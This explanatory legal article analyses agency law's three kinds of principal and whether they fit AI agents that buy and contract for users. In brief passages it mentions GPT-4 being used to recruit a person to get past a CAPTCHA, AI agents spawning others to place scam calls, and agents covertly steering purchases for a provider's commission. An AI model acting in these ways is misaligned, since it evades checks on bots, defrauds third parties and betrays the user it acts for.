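# Disclosed, undisclosed and partially disclosed principals in law governing AI agents

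## What are the three kinds of principal, and who is bound in each case?

Agency law applies when one person (the agent) deals with an outsider (the third party) on behalf of another (the principal), as when a letting agent signs a lease for a landlord or a broker buys grain for a mill. The third party deals with the agent, but the contract may be with the principal, so the law needs rules for who owes what to whom. Those rules depend heavily on whether the third party knew at the time that there was a principal, and who it was. Lawyers now ask how the rules apply to AI agents, software systems that plan and carry out tasks for someone with limited human involvement. A seller may not know that an AI agent placed an order, or for whom.

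Most agency law in the United States comes from state court decisions. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and academics, distils these decisions into books called Restatements. The current one on agency, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, dates from 2006 and replaced the second version, from 1958. Deborah DeMott of Duke University was the Reporter for the third, the scholar responsible for the draft. Courts often cite this Restatement, but it is not a statute and they may decline to follow it. Each section opens with a rule in bold type, the "black letter", followed by comments that give reasons and by short worked illustrations. The American Law Institute (2025) treats the comments as an integral part of the section.

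### Authority

Under § 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when one person agrees that another "shall act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control" and the other consents. Both parties in this definition are persons, so whether software can legally be an agent is a separate question.

An agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has told or shown it, that the principal wants it to act as it does (§ 2.01). It has apparent authority when the third party reasonably believes that the agent may act for the principal, and that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did (§ 2.03).

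An agent can have apparent authority without actual authority. Suppose a hotel tells a furniture maker that a certain broker buys for it, and later dismisses the broker without telling the maker. The dismissal ends the broker's actual authority, but under § 3.11 the apparent authority lasts as long as the maker can reasonably believe that the broker still acts for the hotel. The hotel has to honour an order that the broker places during that time.

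A broker with neither kind of authority cannot commit the hotel unless the hotel later ratifies the order. Without ratification, the broker is personally liable to the maker because, according to Saylor Academy's textbook chapter on agents' liability, anyone who purports to contract for a principal warrants to the third party that the authority exists.

### Three categories, sorted by notice

Section 1.04(2) of the Restatement (Third) defines the three kinds of principal by what the third party has notice of when it interacts with the agent. With a disclosed principal, the third party has notice both that the agent represents someone and of who that is. With an unidentified principal, the third party has notice that there is a principal but not of who it is. With an undisclosed principal, the third party has no notice that the agent represents anybody.

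The kind of principal depends on what the third party has notice of at the time of the dealing. Notice is wider than knowledge because, under § 1.04(4), it also covers what a person has reason to know and what someone has effectively notified them of. The agent's intentions do not matter, and neither do later discoveries, so a seller that learns the buyer's name a month after the sale still dealt with an undisclosed principal. The same principal's category can therefore differ between transactions. If a broker orders from one supplier in a client's name and from another in its own, the client is disclosed to the first supplier and undisclosed to the second.

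A chart in Open Casebook's *Undisclosed Principal* (2025) sorts cases by whether the third party knows that the agent is an agent and whether it knows who the principal is. One of the four combinations is impossible, because nobody can know whom an agent represents without knowing that it represents someone. The other three correspond to the three kinds of principal.

The older name for an unidentified principal is "partially disclosed". In the Restatement (Second) of 1958, the term covered cases in which the third party had notice that the agent "is or may be acting for a principal" but did not know for whom. The Restatement (Third) of 2006 dropped both the label and the words "or may be". The 1958 definition covered a seller who merely suspected that a buyer was acting for someone else, but the 2006 definition covers that seller only if the grounds for suspicion are strong enough to give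 the seller reason to know it.

Not all courts have adopted the new name. In *Stonhard v. Blue Ridge Farms* (2014), excerpted in the New York Appellate Digest's *Agent for Partially Disclosed Principal Is Personally Liable on the Contract*, a New York appellate court relied on the Restatement (Second) and described a man named Sussman as agent for a "partially disclosed principal". In the next sentence, it called the same principal "undisclosed". The slip did no harm there because an agent is ordinarily liable in both situations, but the two categories differ on other points.

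### Who is a party to the contract

Sections 6.01 to 6.03 set out who is bound in each case. The third party is always a party to the contract. The table shows whether the principal and the agent are also parties, assuming that the agent had the authority listed.

| Kind of principal | Authority required | Is the principal a party? | Is the agent a party? | What agreement can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
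| Disclosed (§ 6.01) | Actual or apparent | Yes | No | Agent and third party can agree that the agent is a party too |
| Unidentified (§ 6.02) | Actual or apparent | Yes | Yes | Agent and third party can agree that the agent is not a party |
| Undisclosed (§ 6.03) | Actual | Yes | Yes | The contract can exclude the principal |

The second column follows from the definition of apparent authority. A third party who has never heard of a principal cannot hold a belief about what that principal has authorised, so only actual authority can bind an undisclosed principal to the contract. As for the last column, an agent for an unidentified principal can negotiate a release from liability, because the third party knows that there is a principal and can decide whether that is good enough. An agent for an undisclosed principal can hardly ask for the same release without revealing that the principal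 exists.

The comments to § 6.02 explain why the agent's liability depends on disclosure. A seller that does not know who the principal is cannot check its reputation or assets, and is unlikely to be relying only on its ability to pay. The seller can assess the agent, so the agent is bound by the contract too. Under the comments to § 6.03, the seller's reliance on the agent is more complete, because the agent has dealt with the seller as though it were "the sole party whose legal relations would be affected". The agent is therefore bound by the contract the seller believed it was making with it.

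Battaglia (2018), in *Pearson Beckham Realty, Inc., et al. v. Segall Group, LLC*, quoted that comment for Maryland's Court of Special Appeals in a dispute where a property broker had deliberately relied on the developer he dealt with. The broker, Joseph Fleischmann, had negotiated a restaurant lease with the developer, Matthew Beckham. Fleischmann testified that developers commonly create a single-purpose company shortly before closing, and that a broker typically does not know which company it will be when he agrees his commission. He therefore drafted the commission letter to hold the developer responsible, and Beckham signed it in his own name. The company that became landlord, PBRI-Meyersdale, already existed, but Beckham never mentioned it. He later transferred its interest in the lease and dissolved it. The court upheld a judgment against Beckham personally for $58,320.54. His signature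 alone was enough to make him liable, and his silence about the company was a further ground. The opinion is unreported, so Maryland lawyers cannot cite it as precedent.

Reliance explains the agent's liability better than the principal's. A seller who had never heard of the principal cannot have counted on its money, but still gains a second debtor it did not bargain for. The usual justification for holding the principal liable is that it authorised the deal, controlled the agent and takes the benefit. That benefit includes the right to enforce the contract, so an undisclosed buyer whose goods arrive broken can sue the seller.

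In Scotland, it is unclear who is bound when the principal is unidentified. In *The Strange Case of an Agent Acting for an Unidentified Principal*, Napieraj distinguishes an "election" approach in one older case from a "credit" approach in two others.

### Two hundred chairs

A human broker orders 200 chairs from a furniture maker at $90 each, or $18,000 in all. She is buying for a hotel, which has authorised the purchase. The hotel then refuses the chairs and will not pay. The maker resells them at $70 each, for a total of $14,000, and is $4,000 short.

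If the broker said she was ordering for the hotel and named it, the hotel is a disclosed principal. The maker can sue the hotel for the $4,000 but cannot sue the broker on the contract unless she agreed to be a party as well. If the hotel turns out to be insolvent, the maker bears the loss, because it knew whose promise it was accepting and could have checked the hotel's credit or asked for a deposit.

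Suppose instead that she said she was buying "for a client" and gave no name. The hotel is now an unidentified principal, and the maker can sue the hotel, the broker or both. The maker will probably start with the broker, because it knows where to find her. To avoid being liable herself without naming the hotel, she would have needed the maker to agree that only her client would be liable.

In the last version, the broker orders in her own name without saying that she is acting for anyone. The maker believes she is the buyer and can hold her liable on the contract. Once it discovers the hotel, it can sue the hotel too, since she had actual authority and the contract didn't exclude the hotel. If the broker pays, she can normally recover the money from the hotel, because a principal must indemnify an agent for such losses. That right is worth little if the hotel is insolvent, so by leaving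 the hotel unnamed she has in effect guaranteed its debt.

The maker cannot collect $4,000 twice. Under Section 6.09, unless the contract provides otherwise, a judgment against either the broker or the hotel does not discharge the other's liability. Only payment reduces that liability, by the amount paid. If the maker wins a $4,000 judgment against the broker but can collect only $1,500 from her, the hotel still owes $2,500.

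Saylor Academy describes an older, harsher rule, the "right of election," under which a seller who knows who the hidden principal is but takes judgment against the agent releases the principal. Under that rule, the maker of the chairs would lose the remaining $2,500. Many states soften it by letting the seller choose until it collects on the judgment. The Restatement does not bind the states, so a seller who has discovered a hidden buyer has to find out which rule its state follows before taking judgment against either the buyer or the agent.

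### How much the agent has to reveal

In *Atlantic Salmon A/S v. Curran*, Warner (1992) held for the Appeals Court of Massachusetts that a broker does not escape liability by leaving enough clues for the seller to work out the principal's name. Michael Curran had bought salmon from two Norwegian exporters in the names of two nonexistent corporations, "Boston International Seafood Exchange, Inc." and "Boston Seafood Exchange, Inc." His cheques carried the longer name, he signed them as treasurer, and his business cards gave his title as marketing director.

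When the exporters sued over unpaid deliveries from 1988, Curran replied that he had been acting for Marketing Designs, Inc., a company formed in 1977 to sell motor vehicles. He was its only stockholder, and it had been dissolved in 1983. A certificate filed with the Boston city clerk in December 1987 recorded that Marketing Designs was doing business as Boston Seafood Exchange. The trial judge found for Curran because, in his view, the exporters knew they were dealing with a corporation of some kind and could have learned which one from the public record.

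The appeals court reversed the decision. The exporters had notice of a corporate principal but not of its identity, so under the Restatement (Second) the principal was partially disclosed and Curran was a party to the contracts. Warner held that revealing the name was Curran's responsibility and that the exporters had no duty to look for it: "Actual knowledge is the test." A trade name did not sufficiently identify the principal in the circumstances either. Curran had to pay $153,788.50 to one exporter and $101,759.65 to the other, with interest. His liability did not depend on dishonesty. Warner expressed considerable doubt about Curran's good faith, but the court did not disturb the trial judge's finding of no relevant fraud.

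There is probably little difference between "actual knowledge" and the "notice" of the Restatement (Third), although notice extends to what the third party has reason to know. A person has reason to know what follows from facts they already have, not what a search of the city clerk's files would have revealed. Warner also adopted a passage from an old treatise that treats information as knowledge if a reasonable person would consider it equivalent. Under either wording, an agent who wants to stay out of the contract must make the principal's identity known to the third party, and the existence of a record that the third party could have consulted is not enough.

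### Limits on hidden principals

The law allows undisclosed principals, partly because a buyer may not want to drive up the price by revealing its interest, but it sets limits. One is that the parties can exclude an undisclosed principal in the contract, under § 6.03. A furniture maker that cares whom it supplies can insist on a term stating that the broker buys only for herself. The hotel then has no rights or duties under the contract, and the maker can sue only the broker.

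English law has the same exception. In 2025, the High Court in *MSH Ltd v HCS Ltd* started from a 1968 judgment of Lord Denning, which said that an undisclosed principal can sue and be sued on a contract except where the contract's terms "expressly or impliedly confine it to the parties". Implied exclusion is harder to apply, since a seller who never thought about hidden buyers is unlikely to have written anything about them.

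Under § 6.11(4), if an agent for an undisclosed principal falsely tells the third party that it acts for no one, the third party may avoid the contract, provided that the principal or the agent had notice that the third party would not have dealt with this principal. Suppose the maker has refused to supply the hotel since an earlier unpaid bill, the broker knows it, and when asked directly she says that the chairs are for her own showroom. The maker can cancel. It could not cancel under § 6.11(4) if nobody had asked and she had kept quiet, or if she had lied but the maker had no objection to the hotel. Cancelling suits a maker that still has its chairs and wants nothing to do with the hotel, but a maker that wants its $4,000 as damages for breach has to keep the contract in force.

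The remaining limit protects third parties when the agent exceeds its instructions. An undisclosed principal cannot confer apparent authority, but § 2.06 largely prevents it from avoiding liability by relying on private restrictions that no seller could have discovered. (Open Casebook cites § 2.06 for the agent's liability, but that rule is in § 6.03; § 2.06 covers the principal's.) Under § 2.06(1), an undisclosed principal is liable to a third party who justifiably changed position to its detriment because of the agent's unauthorised conduct, if the principal had notice of that conduct and of the likelihood that others would act on it, and failed to take reasonable steps to warn them. If a hotel asked only for tables but hears that the broker has ordered chairs and the maker has begun cutting the wood, it risks liability under this rule by letting the work go on.

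Under § 2.06(2), the principal may not rely on instructions that reduce the agent's authority below what a third party would reasonably have believed it to be "if the principal had been disclosed". Suppose the hotel told the broker to pay no more than $80 a chair, but she agreed to $90. A court has to ask whether the maker, had it known about the hotel, would reasonably have believed she had authority to pay $90. The answer is uncertain for a broker engaged for a single order, because the hotel has done little that would support such a belief.

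The rule has more force where the principal has put the agent in charge of a business. In the English case of *Watteau v Fenwick* (1893), brewers bought a beerhouse and kept on its former owner as manager. They left his name over the door but forbade him to buy cigars. A supplier sold him cigars on credit, believing he owned the business, and recovered the price from the brewers. The Restatement (Second) explained such results by an "inherent agency power" that arose from the agency relationship itself and required neither actual nor apparent authority. The Third abandoned that concept, which critics had found hard to define, and covers these cases with § 2.06 and other specific rules.

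## Do the categories work when the agent is software?

The three categories assume that the agent is a person. Under § 1.04(5) of the Restatement (Third), a principal or agent must be an individual, a government, or an organisation or other entity with the legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations. A computer program has no such capacity. The American Law Institute therefore wrote in comment e to the same section: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." An instrumentality is a tool whose acts count in law as those of its user, so a hotel that orders chairs through an AI agent has ordered them itself.

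DeMott (2006), in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, compared a program that makes contracts to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. If the program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user foresaw, the user is in the same position as someone using any other faulty tool. By contrast, she noted, an employer does not have to pay when an employee goes off on a "frolic" and injures someone. She classed ships with programs because a ship does not control the lawyer who defends it and cannot appoint its own agents, even though maritime law sometimes lets people sue a ship.

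### The dispute over software as a legal agent

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) describes an apparent consensus that AI agents are not agents in law. He also points out that the Institute cited only one article, from 2000, in support of comment e, and none of the earlier work that disagreed. The words "at present" in comment e leave room for a different rule later. Better software alone would not change the rule, because § 1.04(5) depends on legal capacity, not intelligence. A court or legislature would have to give programs the capacity to hold rights and owe obligations.

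Chopra and White, in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), would extend agency law to programs and argue that a program could be a legal person. Their practical argument is that a court that treats a program as an agent can ask whether it acted within its authority, which gives the court a principled way to release the user from some contracts that the program should never have made. Matthew Scherer (2018), whom Kolt quotes, adds that agency law already deals with intelligent agents who use their discretion and sometimes disobey. DeMott describes a rule that gives this position some support, although it concerns minors, who are still persons. A minor can act as an agent and bind a principal to a contract that the minor could not make alone, so the power to bind someone else does not depend on being able to bind oneself.

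Anthony Bellia wrote in 2001 that bots follow their programmers' instructions without exercising judgment, and that calling them agents would make the agency relationship unrecognisable. Kolt considers such descriptions of the technology out of date. Shawn Bayern argues in *Algorithms, Agreements, and Agency* (2020) that ordinary agreements are a simpler way than agency law to give algorithms legal effect, however capable the software is. For example, a hotel and a furniture maker could agree that any message from the hotel's purchasing system counts as an order. Matthew Oliver (2021) also prefers ordinary contract law, including its rules on offers and mistakes.

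The two sides disagree most sharply about unauthorised contracts. Chopra and White want a way to release the user from some of them. Simon Chesterman (2021) sees that as a defect, because it would free users from responsibility just where AI systems are hardest to control. Suppose the hotel tells its AI agent to pay no more than $80 a chair and the agent agrees to $90. If the program is a tool, the hotel has to pay $90 unless the contract rules on mistake excuse it. If the program is an agent, the hotel can reply that it never authorised the price. Unless apparent authority or § 2.06 made the hotel liable, the maker's claim would be against the agent for acting without authority, and this agent owns nothing. Making software an agent without giving it assets could therefore leave sellers worse off than they are now.

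In *Algorithmic Contracts*, Scholz (2017) takes an intermediate position and proposes treating some algorithms as "constructive agents", only for forming contracts, when their role resembles that of a human agent. The company using the algorithm would be bound because it had authorised or ratified the contract.

### Contracts made by electronic agents

Courts do not have to settle this dispute to enforce a contract made by software. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model statute that 49 states have adopted, according to the newsletter profhoffman. It uses the term "electronic agent" for a program or other automated means that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing each step. Despite the name, an electronic agent is not an agent in law. DeMott notes that the Act's definition of a "person" excludes electronic agents and that the official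 commentary calls them tools.

Under § 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions" (Ohio's version, quoted in Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms*). An electronic agent can also form a contract with an individual. Section 9 attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act, and under the official comment, the acts of a person's electronic agent count as the person's own. A seller can prove attribution in any manner, for example by showing that the order passed a security check that only the buyer's system could pass.

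If the hotel's AI agent sends an order and the maker's sales software accepts it, the hotel and the maker have a contract, although nobody at either business has seen it. To enforce it, the maker must show that the order came from the hotel. UETA helps with that only if the maker already has some evidence, because neither section requires the hotel or its software to give a name.

Businesses have occasionally argued that their software was more than a tool. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, describe a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. The airline denied liability for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives". According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce*, this defence amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and the tribunal held that the chatbot was simply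 part of the airline's website. The customer's claim concerned misleading information, not a contract made by the chatbot, but the tribunal's reasoning matches comment e.

### What the seller loses

UETA gives the seller a contract with the user, but no substitute for the human agent who would be liable if the principal were unnamed. Desai and Riedl observe that this liability also gives a human agent a reason to name the principal. An AI agent faces no such liability, so if the user prefers to stay hidden, nobody on the buyer's side has a comparable reason to identify the user.

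Michalski's short answer in *How to Sue a Robot* (2018) is that nobody can sue a robot, because robots are property. Penalties also do not deter software that does not value money. Programmers could perhaps make software value money, but Oliver objects that a program protecting its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else. Agency law tries to prevent such conflicts in human agents.

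Bayern's *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes how a legally enforceable agreement can direct a legal person, such as a company, to act as an algorithm determines. A company set up this way would count as a person under § 1.04(5), so it could be an agent and a defendant. But a seller could collect only what the company owned, and its founders might give it very few assets.

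The seller also loses a remedy against impostors. In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), which DeMott discusses, Albert Arillotta emailed a railway company to buy old railcars for scrap. He wrote from an address at Recovery Express's domain and said he was from "interstate demolition and recovery express". His cheque for $115,757.36 bounced, and Interstate Demolition no longer existed by the time of the suit, so the railway sued Recovery Express, which had let him use the address. The court held that an email address alone did not give him apparent authority, reasoning that otherwise even a night watchman could bind a company to the same contracts as its president.

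A furniture maker that receives an order from a program using a hotel's email address would face the same difficulty. The railway at least knew the name of the man who claimed to represent Recovery Express, and the law holds people liable for false claims of authority. If a program makes the false claim, the furniture maker has to find out who was running it.

### Two hundred chairs, ordered by an AI agent

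Suppose the hotel orders the 200 chairs through an AI agent instead of a broker, then refuses them as before, and the maker loses $4,000. The table shows who owes the $4,000, assuming the hotel authorised the order and the contract neither excludes the hotel nor releases the agent.

| What the maker was told | Human broker | AI agent as the hotel's tool | Provider as the hotel's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
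| The chairs are for the hotel, by name | Hotel | Hotel | Hotel |
| The chairs are for a client, with no name | Hotel and broker | Hotel | Hotel and provider |
| Nothing about anyone else | Hotel and broker | Hotel | Hotel and provider |

If the AI agent is a tool, there is strictly no agent and so no principal. The hotel is just a buyer that has not given its name. If the maker knows the name anyway, it is no worse off than with a human broker. Otherwise, it loses the protection of being able to sue the broker as well as the hotel, and its only debtor is a hotel it cannot identify.

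How much this matters depends on the sale. The chair maker needs a delivery address, which will probably lead it to the hotel, and a maker that takes full payment in advance has little left to collect. A seller of data or online advertising that gives credit to an unfamiliar account may have no way to trace the buyer. Tracing the buyer also does not help if the buyer is insolvent, whereas the broker would still have owed the $4,000.

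### The provider as the user's agent

The last column of the table depends on treating the provider as the hotel's agent. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, warn companies that sell AI shopping assistants of this risk. The software cannot be a legal agent, but a customer might persuade a court that they had delegated authority to the company operating it. The court would look at how the customer set up the assistant and what terms they had accepted, among other things.

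*Agents Aren't Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, treats the provider as the only plausible candidate for legal agent, though not in every case. In one example, a literary agency, LitAI, uses AI agents to pitch a new author's book to publishers. LitAI is the author's legal agent, and the software is its tool. But if a traveller asks an airline's AI agent to book a flight on that airline, the traveller is at most the third party, because the software belongs to the seller. The same program could therefore play different legal roles depending on who deploys it and for whom.

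The obstacle is the definition in § 1.01, which requires the provider to agree to act on the user's behalf and under the user's control. In *Batzel v. Smith*, another of DeMott's cases, a sponsor gave a website operator $8,000. The court found no agency because the sponsor had no right to control what the operator published, and hoping to benefit from the arrangement was not enough. A provider could likewise argue that it sells access to software and takes no instructions from its customers. That argument is stronger for a company that supplies a general-purpose model than for one that takes a shopping request, chooses a seller and places the order.

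If the provider is an agent, it owes the maker $4,000 whenever its software doesn't name the hotel. Like the broker, a provider with millions of users would be guaranteeing the debts of all the users it didn't disclose, so it would have a strong reason to make its software name them or to get sellers to agree that only the user is liable. Treating providers as agents would restore the incentive to disclose, which disappears when the program is only a tool.

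Providers can try to avoid this result in their terms of service. Stern and Greenwood found that some existing terms state an agency relationship, but they suggest other providers may prefer to call themselves independent contractors, because agents owe demanding duties to their principals. Cheong and colleagues note that terms of service often require arbitration, rule out class actions and cap the provider's liability.

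These clauses restrict the user's claims against the provider but not the maker's, because the maker never agreed to them. A $100 liability cap in the hotel's contract with the provider would not reduce a $4,000 debt to the maker. The terms can still hurt the maker indirectly, as evidence that the provider never agreed to act for the hotel. If a court accepts that evidence, there is no agency and the maker has only one debtor.

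However, under § 1.02 of the Restatement, what the parties call their relationship does not determine whether it is agency. The label "independent contractor" is especially weak evidence against agency, since many brokers are both independent contractors and agents. If a provider disclaims agency but chooses sellers and places orders for its users, a court could still find that it is their agent. Stern and Greenwood suggest that some providers may instead pay another company to act as the customer's legal agent, much as a "merchant of record" takes on some liability for other companies' sales. A seller would then have a second debtor that had agreed to the role.

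### Shadow principals

So far the hotel has been the only principal, but the provider also influences what the hotel's AI agent does, through training, standing instructions and commercial arrangements that the hotel may never see. In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for the companies that design, build and market AI agents. She describes their influence over an agent's actions as "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete", even while the agent is supposedly acting for its user. She argues that current agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with these companies and that their presence undermines the law's aims. She would adapt the existing tools rather than abandon them.

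Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, had used the term "shadow principal" a few months earlier and more broadly, to include advertisers and other businesses as well as providers. They focus on the economic question of whose goals the agent serves, and they worry that users will wrongly believe they have exclusive control. They expect some advertisers to move their budgets from websites to AI development as people send agents to browse for them.

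This kind of influence does not make a provider a principal under the Restatement. Suppose the provider's software steers the hotel towards this maker because the maker pays the provider a commission. The provider gains from the sale, but nobody bought the chairs on its behalf, and *Batzel* suggests that a hope of profit is not enough. The provider would probably not owe the maker the price as a principal. But if it were the hotel's agent, taking a secret commission would breach its duty of loyalty to the hotel.

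The answer would change if the provider had a real share in the purchase. Under § 3.16 of the Restatement, two or more people can be coprincipals by appointing the same agent for the same transaction. If the provider and the hotel were buying the chairs together and the AI agent named only the hotel, the hotel would be a disclosed principal and the provider an undisclosed one. But the Restatement has no category for a company that influences the choice of chairs without being a buyer, because its three kinds of principal depend on what the seller knows about the people behind a contract, not on who influenced the decision.

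Kolt raises a harder case, in which a buyer's AI agent negotiates the price with a seller's AI agent and the same company operates both. If each program is just its user's tool, the hotel and the maker have bargained with each other. If the company is the legal agent of both, it has a conflict of interest and would ordinarily need informed consent from each. The maker might know the hotel's name but not that the same company operates both negotiators.

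### AI agents that appoint other agents

AI agents can also pass work to other agents. Kolt's example is AutoGPT, an early AI agent that could create others to carry out parts of a task. In agency law, under § 3.15, a subagent is a person whom an agent appoints to do some of the agent's work, and the appointing agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. An agent can usually appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes the principal consents, or in an emergency when it cannot reach the principal.

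Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents cannot be subagents. A subagent must be personally liable to the principal and must put the principal's interests ahead of those of the agent that appointed it. An AI agent cannot pay damages, and its developer's instructions override its user's.

If all the programs are the hotel's tools, their number makes no difference to the maker, which still needs only the hotel's name. This changes when the chain passes through another business. Suppose the hotel's AI agent asks a purchasing company to buy the chairs for the hotel, and the purchasing company's AI agent places the order. The purchasing company is a legal person and can be the hotel's agent. If its software does not name the hotel, the purchasing company is liable for the price too, so the maker needs the names of both businesses to know everyone who owes it money. An identifier for the program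 that sent the order would be of little use unless it led to at least one of them.

A chain can also include people. Researchers testing the language model GPT-4 used it to recruit an online worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out of websites. Suppose the hotel's AI agent similarly hires a freelancer to telephone the maker, and he says the chairs are for a client. If the AI agent is the hotel's tool, the hotel has hired him, and he is the agent of an unidentified principal. The maker can sue him for the $4,000. He is entitled to recover it from the hotel but may not know that a hotel was involved.

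## Should AI agents have to say what they are and whom they act for?

People who want AI agents to identify themselves can mean different things. An AI agent that places an order could reveal some or all of four facts: that it is an AI system, that it acts for someone, who that person is, and what that person has authorised. The table shows what a furniture maker who receives an order for 200 chairs would learn from each fact.

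| Fact | What the order might state | What the maker still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| AI status | An AI system placed this order | Who is buying |
| Existence of a principal | The chairs are for a client | Who the client is |
| Identity of the principal | The client is the hotel, by name | Whether the hotel authorised the order |
| Authority | The hotel will pay up to $90 a chair | Whether that is true |

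The three categories of principal depend only on the second and third facts. The fourth affects whether the hotel has to honour the order. Apparent authority must rest on something the hotel said or did, so a broker's own assurance that the hotel will pay $90 does not create it. If the hotel published the limit, the maker could rely on it, and the hotel would have a good defence against a demand for $95.

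### What a seller learns from an AI label

The Restatement does not deal with AI labels, but its definitions suggest what effect they might have. A human buyer may be buying for herself, so a seller who knows nothing more has no reason to think she has a principal. Software cannot own goods or owe money for them, so a seller who learns that an AI system placed the order has reason to know that it was acting for a person. Under the Restatement, reason to know counts as notice.

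If courts applied the categories to AI agents, by analogy or by treating the provider as the user's agent, an AI label could turn an undisclosed principal into an unidentified one. The provider could then ask the maker to release it from liability, but the maker still would not know the user's name.

Sometimes the label would not achieve even that. If a purchasing company's AI agent orders the chairs through the company's own account, the maker will probably assume that the company is the buyer, and the AI label gives the maker no reason to suspect that a hotel is also involved.

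An AI agent can also name its principal without revealing that it is an AI. If the order comes through the hotel's account, the maker knows whom to sue and may never learn that no human typed it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds that someone who knows they are dealing with an AI may still not know which one. They might take more care if they knew that the system was unusually vulnerable to attack.

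### Disclosure to the user

Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* discusses disclosure mainly as a duty that an agent owes its user. Kolt uses agency law as an "analytic lens" and says he does not directly examine how it applies to AI agents. He starts from § 8.11 of the Restatement, which requires an agent to make reasonable efforts to give the principal facts that the principal would want or that are material to the agent's duties. He thinks it is reasonable to expect something similar of AI agents, but notes that how to establish what an AI agent "knows" is an open scientific question.

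He also describes a duty to tell users about possible conflicts of interest, and a duty of confidentiality that would stop AI agents from disclosing information against the user's interests. The duty of confidentiality could conflict with disclosing the principal. If the maker would charge the hotel more once it knew the hotel's name, an AI agent bound by confidentiality should withhold the name unless another rule requires the agent to disclose it.

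Kolt discusses identifiers under "visibility", one of his three principles for governing AI agents, which aims to make it easier to see how they are built and what they do. He cites a proposal for identifiers that indicate when an AI agent is involved in an activity, along with real-time surveillance and logs. An identifier that showed only that an AI agent was involved would supply just the first of the four facts. Kolt's discussions of disclosure and visibility do not use the categories of disclosed, unidentified and undisclosed principals. Desai and Riedl criticise him for focusing on harm to principals and omitting the protection that agency law gives third parties in contracts. The criticism is fair for contracts, but Kolt does discuss other harm to third parties under another principle, "inclusivity", including unfair price discrimination by an AI agent running an online business.

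### Labels, registrations and IDs

Kolt refers readers to several more detailed proposals. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, called for labels on AI agents in a 2024 article for *The Atlantic*. Desai and Riedl describe his idea as a sort of licence plate, which the authorities can use to find out who owns a car, though the plate itself does not show this. They object that bad actors would ignore the requirement, as they ignore rules against spam, and that such a law might never pass.

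*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, published by OpenAI in 2023, comes closer to principal disclosure. In it, Shavit and colleagues suggest giving each AI agent a unique identifier, similar to a business registration, that contains information about its user. They would keep identifiers optional and allow anonymity in many circumstances, to limit surveillance of how people use AI. In high-stakes dealings, such as those involving private data or financial transactions, the other side could demand an identifier before going ahead, so that it knows a human can be held accountable. They expect fraudsters to try hard to fake these identifiers. They also mention that authorities could trace the user indirectly, by tracking who has access to the bank account that the AI agent uses.

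Chan and colleagues give the fullest account of what an ID might contain. Their model is the tail number of an aircraft, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and leads to its maintenance and incident history. The equivalent for AI is an "instance", which is roughly one user's chat session with a system. An ID would combine a unique string for the instance with "attributes", meaning any information that might help someone decide how to deal with it. For a basic version, they tentatively suggest that the company running the AI include or link to:

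- a system card, which is a document describing the AI system and how it performed in tests
- a database of incidents involving the system
- the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created

None of these identifies the user. Chan and colleagues say that adding a user identifier may be appropriate only in high-stakes settings, such as when a company uses AI to interface with critical infrastructure. They suggest that even then, it may be right to let only government authorities see who the user is. Under these limits, a furniture maker with an unpaid invoice could not learn the user's identity. Another possible attribute, the name of the company running the AI, might be more useful to the furniture maker, who could at least use it to work out where to send a complaint or a court order.

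During an interaction, the ID would go to the AI agent's user and to the services and other AI agents that the agent deals with. Auditors and regulators might get it later from records. The issuer could show different attributes to different readers, but Chan and colleagues warn that it would be hard to stop readers from passing on what they had seen.

The links between instances would help when AI agents create other agents. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user's AI agent creates several more to make scam phone calls, possibly through different AI companies. The telephone company records their IDs, and investigators follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that investigators could probably do the same with internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time in this case.

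To trust an AI agent's ID, the recipient needs to know that nobody altered it in transit, that the named issuer issued it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Existing encryption and digital signatures could verify much of this, but they cannot guarantee that the information in the ID is correct or that the user authorised the deal. In the railcar case, *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express*, better proof that the buyer's email address was genuine would not have helped the railway, because he lacked authority to buy for the company.

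Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with IDs, and think that AI agents without them should still have access to services. They think the case for requiring IDs is strongest when AI agents make large financial transactions or contact people. They do not say how large a transaction would have to be.

### Leaving disclosure to merchants

Desai and Riedl explain the categories as they apply to human agents, and think agency law can help with AI agents only by analogy. They think the liability that encourages human agents to name their principals is efficient, because the agent is best placed to tell the seller who the principal is, and the seller can then judge the deal properly. Any dispute is also likely to involve one defendant instead of two, which should cost less.

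They find nothing equivalent in the standard computer science model of an agent, which concerns how well software achieves the objective someone has given it, not whether a seller knows whom it is acting for. But they think software could end up disclosing more reliably than people do, because a programmer can build in a disclosure requirement that the software has little room to disobey, while a human agent can always decide to risk the penalty.

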